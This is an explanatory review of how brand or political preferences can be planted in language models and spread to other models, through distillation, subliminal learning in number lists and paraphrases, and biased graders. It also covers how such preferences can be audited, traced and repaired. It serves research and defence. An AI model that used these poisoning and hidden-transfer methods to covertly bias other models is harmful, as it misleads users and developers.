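Developers often have an existing model answer thousands of questions and train a new one on the answers. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether poisoning spreads this way. One of their poisoned models wrote only favourable comments about Donald Trump. The attacks worked well on the poisoned models, but when those models answered ordinary sets of questions, less than 0.1% of the answers contained the planted material.

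The planted material was rare because only 0.00% to 0.24% of questions touched the poisoned subjects, depending on the subject and the dataset. The second developer chooses the questions, so adding more poison to the first model would not help the attacker much. Liang and colleagues conclude that a model trained on answers to these questions is unlikely to inherit the poison.

A low rate can still be harmful. In Tülu 3, a public collection of 939,343 questions, 0.24% is about 2,250 questions. Slocum and colleagues' models began to adopt false claims after training on roughly that many documents, though those documents made up half of the training data. The rate could also be far higher if a company used shopping questions to generate training data for a shopping assistant.

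Two other things would weaken the transfer of a brand preference. People ask about Epson printers much less often than about Trump, and supervised fine-tuning may already have removed most of the preference from the model that writes the answers. To test whether the preference transfers, researchers would have to plant it in pretraining, align the model, collect its answers, train a second model on a mix that includes them, and measure the second model's preference. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a product.

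### Preferences hidden in unrelated text

A preference can pass from one model to another through text that never mentions the preference. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the experiment that Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

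*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than they would have otherwise. Cloud and colleagues got similar effects with code and worked maths problems. They also reported that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to have the same base model.

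One proposed explanation, which Feng and colleagues attribute to Zur and colleagues, is that a model's weights link unrelated tokens. Raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, so the teacher writes those numbers more often. Training the student on those numbers then makes "owl" more likely in its output. A different base model would presumably link "owl" to other numbers, so training it on the same lists would do little to make "owl" more likely.

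Later studies have reproduced the effect but found it fragile. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) transferred a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) got meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found no transfer in Llama 3.1, and in other models transfer depended on small details of the test. A Qwen student trained with its standard opening instructions named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same instructions, but in 12.9% when tested with none, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

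Nief and colleagues blamed the training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. Feng and colleagues saw the same contrast in student models trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named cats 3% of the time after full training and 87% with the smallest possible adapter.

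But Feng and colleagues reject the idea that LoRA itself is responsible. Using more unique data, or limiting how far training moves the weights in other ways, also strengthened the transfer. Full training could pass on the preference too, though it needed far more number lists than a small adapter did. A developer who trains on millions of machine-written examples may have enough for full training to pass on a preference.

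The danger is limited because the two models need to share a base model, but successive models from one company can share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 began from the same initial weights, and used this to explain why preferences passed between them. A company can also meet the condition by fine-tuning an open model on the output of another version of the same model. Some transfer occurs between different base models, but Feng and colleagues found it weak when the data consisted of numbers.

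Transfer between different models is easier when the teacher answers ordinary questions. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher has a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and researchers remove every answer that refers to the country. Students built on a different base model can still pick up the preference. Later work found that the remaining answers contain subtle traces of it that people and language models can often spot, so phantom transfer is closer to training on ordinary slanted text.

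A brand comparison may be harder to pass on than a favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* found that transfer failed for statements that relate several things, such as "AI is superior to humans", and "HP printers are better than Epson printers" has the same form. A general liking for HP is more like a liking for owls, so it may pass on more easily. But many of these teacher models were instructed to think about their animal all the time, and a preference learned from planted web text would probably be much weaker.

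### Models that rewrite or grade training text

In Graf and colleagues' test, a model with no planted preference rewrote pages containing planted brand claims, and most of the claims survived. A rewriting model might also add a preference of its own. Gisler and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects as faithfully as possible. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal.

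After the student was trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, its preference for dolphins was 19 points higher than that of a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference was 11 points for eagles and less than 3 points for elephants and wolves. For owls, it was too uncertain to count as an effect.

The content of the sentences made little difference. When the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about them, such as a claim that they are vicious bullies, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A developer who read these paraphrases would have no reason to expect the student to prefer dolphins.

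*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, with a preference for tigers. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. Gisler and colleagues tested only this pairing, so their experiments don't cover a developer who uses another company's model to rewrite pages for its own newly pretrained model.

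A model can pass on a preference without writing any training text, if its scores are used to select the text another model trains on. Feng and colleagues studied a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing dataset of answer pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. A model scores each pair twice, once with an instruction such as "You love owls" and once without it. The researchers keep the pairs for which the instruction most increases the model's preference for the better answer, then train a student model on them with direct preference optimization. The student can acquire the bias described in the instruction.

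This selection picks out the pairs that the bias explains best. A grader with a slight preference for HP would also judge clarity, accuracy and safety, so its preference would affect far fewer choices. It would matter most when two equally good answers recommend different printers. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a planted brand preference an ordinary grader passes on to the next model.

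## How can a planted preference be detected and undone?

Anyone can test whether an assistant prefers HP to Epson, but the result doesn't show whether someone planted the preference. The assistant may have learned from honest reviews that HP's printers are better, or it may favour the more famous name. Alignment training may also have changed its preference by accident. To distinguish planting from these other causes, an auditor needs a baseline, which is how often the same model would choose HP if nobody had planted anything.

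### Preferences that nobody planted

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories. The models most often answered Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend a brand and then pick one. The most common answer changed between the two questions in 26 categories, mostly from a market leader to a smaller or more specialised brand. Someone who saw only the recommendations might suspect Brooks of planting the preference.

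Parikh then tested three open models after each stage of training. Between SFT and DPO, the probability of choosing the brand that models pick over the brand that they name rose by 11 to 24 percentage points. The DPO data is very unlikely to have taught this directly, because the better answer named the picked brand only three times in 260,000 answer pairs for Olmo 3. Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the models that judge which answers are better. In Tulu 3, one of the three models tested, DPO moved the picks about 8 points towards the brands recommended by GPT-4o, which had rated the answers used in training. All three models come from one laboratory, and in the smaller Olmo model the actual answers changed later, during reinforcement learning.

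The ideal baseline for detecting a planted preference is a model that differs only in lacking the planted text, but outsiders can't train one. Other companies' assistants can't replace it, because they may have been trained on the same planted pages and have their own leanings. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* that Gemini and GPT markedly favour American entities, while China's DeepSeek is more balanced.

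### Tests from outside

An auditor can keep the product the same and change only the brand name. To compare HP and Epson, the auditor can describe two invented printers with the same price, speed and rating, label one HP and the other Epson, and then swap the names. The auditor should also swap the order in which the printers are listed. When Chu and Hou varied quality, position and brand together, a product's position in the list explained 6.5% of the variation in its rank, while its brand explained only 1.2%.

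Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked four models to rank five real product web pages and changed only the names on one page. The page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand than under an invented one. A less popular real brand also beat the invented one, by 0.19 places, but a better-known brand had no significant advantage over a less-known one. Almost any familiar brand will probably beat an invented name, so an auditor who suspects a campaign for HP should compare HP with other established brands.

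An auditor could use popularity as another baseline and look for brands that appear far more often than it predicts. Monaco and colleagues also counted how often three AI search engines mentioned 1,176 brands, and compared this with the number of Google searches for each name in Italy. Popular brands generally came up more often, but the correlation never exceeded 0.47, so many brands would stand out without having planted anything.

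If a campaign published only in English, the preference might be weaker when the auditor asks in German or Japanese. Waight and colleagues made this comparison for state media, using questions on other subjects as a control. A printer audit needs a control too, because HP may get better reviews in some countries than in others.

An auditor can compare a model trained before a campaign with one trained after it, both with web search off. This cancels out the preferences that the two versions share, but not the effects of a new alignment recipe, which Parikh's figures suggest could be larger than those of a campaign. The auditor should therefore also track other pairs of brands and look for a change that affects only HP and Epson.

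Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing two samples of answers from the same model. Any gap between them is noise, because the true difference is zero. To learn how large a change the test could detect, Kaplan also fine-tuned two models on known proportions of harmful medical advice. The model that reasoned before answering behaved no worse after training on three-quarters harmful advice than after training on correct advice. With its reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Nobody knows whether reasoning also masks brand preferences, but an auditor can guard against this by running the test with reasoning on and off.

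### How many questions does an audit need?

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant to choose between HP and Epson in many different situations, and takes 50% as the baseline. The number of questions needed to detect a shift of size $\delta$ is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\, p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} = 784.$$

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With 800 questions, an unbiased model usually chooses HP between 46.5% and 53.5% of the time. A model whose true rate is 55% falls outside that range in about four audits out of five.

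But an auditor does better to compare the model with an earlier version than with 50%, which is often the wrong baseline. The smallest clean model that Graf and colleagues trained favoured the promoted brands in 55.3% of comparisons, so an audit of this size would probably have reported it as biased. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for comparing two models and recommends asking both the same questions, because much of the variation between questions then cancels out. The table applies the formula to choices near 50%.

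| Comparison | Shift to detect | Different questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 50% | 5 points | 784 |
| Earlier version, answers unrelated | 5 points | 1,568 |
| Earlier version, answers correlated at 0.5 | 5 points | 784 |
| Earlier version, answers correlated at 0.5 | 2.6 points | about 2,900 |

The last row uses the shift that remained after SFT in Graf and colleagues' largest model, with labelled text at the highest poison rate. An auditor would need to ask thousands of questions about two printer brands to detect a shift of that size.

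The questions also have to be different from one another. Asking 20 questions 40 times each gives 800 answers but much less information than asking 800 different questions. When Miller accounted for related questions in one reading test, the standard error tripled. An audit with that problem would need about nine times as many questions to reach the same precision.

In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) suggests running a small pilot to decide how often to repeat each question. One or two runs of each question gave a reliable measurement for a set of 250 distinct brand questions, but even five runs were not enough for a set of five versions of a single gift question. Żatuchin works for a company that sells such audits, and the current version of the paper withdraws earlier results based on synthetic data.

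A regulator who screens 1,000 brands that nobody has promoted would get about 50 false alarms at the 5% significance level. It would be safer to test the flagged brands again with new questions before concluding that anyone promoted them.

### Tracing an answer to training text

A developer can search the training corpus for the source of a suspicious answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Olmo models. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the rarest and lists documents that contain them. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds by using a prebuilt index, which sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there.

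The tool would help most with a distinctive invention such as the Halden Prize. A common sentence about reliable printers might match honest reviews as well as planted ones, and the tool retrieves at most ten passages for each stretch of text. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

Exact matching fails when text is reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. An attacker who rewords planted text to get past deduplication would also make it harder to trace.

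Influence functions address cause more directly by estimating how much a training document changed the probability of an answer, but Liu and colleagues consider them to require too much computation for trillions of tokens. A developer who already suspects certain pages could instead train two small models, one with the pages and one without, and compare their preferences. The result might not hold for a much larger model.

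A developer could also search the corpus by collecting sentences that compare products, grouping them by meaning and looking for many similar claims that appeared on different sites within days of each other. Tang and colleagues used similar timing clues to find coordinated promotional accounts. A popular new printer also attracts a burst of reviews, so the developer would need to compare it with other printers launched at about the same time. This method also works less well when publication dates are missing.

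### Harmless test claims

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which survive in the finished model. A developer could test planted preferences the same way, by inventing 30 pairs of printer brands, planting between 100 and 100,000 texts in favour of one brand in each pair, and measuring the preference after every training stage.

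This would show how much text an attacker needs, though it wouldn't reveal a real attacker. If 1,000 texts had no effect and 50,000 did, the developer could concentrate on finding large campaigns. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the planted material to test detection methods. One team could plant the claims, and another team that doesn't know the names could try to find them.

The main drawback is that the developer deliberately adds false claims to a commercial model's training data. Using invented names that customers are unlikely to type would limit the harm. The test claims must also resemble real campaigns, since results from short dialogues may not apply to buying guides.

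### Filtering the training data

Graf and colleagues propose three defences against text that outsiders add to web pages. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how each defence would work.

| Defence | How it works | What it would miss | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat comments separately | Remove reader comments, or filter them apart from the article | Text on a company's own site | Honest reviews and advice from readers |
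| Weigh text by its source | Flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight | Sponsored articles on trusted sites | Good articles that have open comment sections |
| Compare snapshots over time | Treat reader text added between crawls as riskier | Pages that contained the planted text from the start | Storage, and genuine discussions that grew between crawls |

Even an accurate filter can remove more honest text than planted text. If a corpus holds a million honest product comparisons and 1,000 planted ones, a filter that catches 90% of the planted texts and wrongly removes 1% of the honest ones would delete 900 planted texts and 10,000 honest ones. Zhang and colleagues add that broad filters can remove accounts of the experiences of marginalised people.

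Languages with little text online are especially vulnerable, because attackers can probably flood them more easily and developers have less text to spare. Giving less weight to open forums may greatly reduce the share of training text written by ordinary speakers and increase the share from state media or company pages.

Website owners can stop some planted text before a crawler collects it. Graf and colleagues recommend requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and flagging repetitive comments. Many sites with comments run on a few platforms such as WordPress, so a change to one platform could protect many sites.

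### Repairing the model

The surest repair is to remove the planted text and pretrain the model again. This works only if the developer can find the text, including articles that repeat its claims. It also costs as much as training a new model, so the developer may prefer to leave the text out of the next model's training data and use a cheaper repair on the current model until then.

The developer could add **balancing documents** that favour the other brand. In the earlier tally of printer comparisons, 150 passages for brand B would cancel the 150 planted for brand A and bring the share back to 50%. Churina and colleagues' results give this approach some support, since true passages cancelled most of the effect of false ones when they made up a large majority. But if honest reviewers had favoured brand A by 60 to 40, aiming for 50% would erase a real difference. The developer would also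 be using the attacker's method, though adding independent test results instead of praise for brand B could reduce that problem.

**Fine-tuning for even-handed comparisons** takes less compute. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning already weakened the measured preference in Graf and colleagues' models, so training on examples that compare two brands fairly might weaken it further. But this training might only hide the preference, so the developer should repeat the audit after any later fine-tuning.

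Preference fine-tuning can have side effects on unrelated subjects. In Parikh's tests, when asked for a sauce, the smaller Olmo model had a 5% probability of choosing pesto before alignment and 67% after DPO. A developer who uses DPO to correct a printer preference should check that it hasn't created new preferences for cameras or cars.

**Answering from retrieved sources** might bypass the weights, but only when the assistant searches, which it doesn't always do. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search for all 42 brand questions, and it never searched. In Monaco and colleagues' study, Gemini searched in only 44% of the cases where it could.

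Web search didn't weaken the preference for popular brands either. Monaco and colleagues found that a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with web search off, and in 0.89 more with it on. One reason may be that a model can put familiar names into its searches. On travel questions, GPT's first search included 45% of the most popular brands it went on to mention, compared with 7% of the least popular.

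Retrieval can also replace a bias in the weights with one in the search results. Chu and Hou added a small retrieval system to their skincare test. When it gave the models only five of the ten products, the famous brand was never among them, so the models never recommended it. When it gave them all ten, the results were about the same as without retrieval.

A developer could also hide the brand names while the model compares the retrieved specifications, then restore them in the answer. This should weaken a preference tied to the name, but the rest of the text may still reveal the brand. When Monaco and colleagues removed all the names from a product page, models still guessed the brand correctly 38% of the time. Hiding the names would also stop the model from using accurate knowledge about a brand, such as how often its printers break down.
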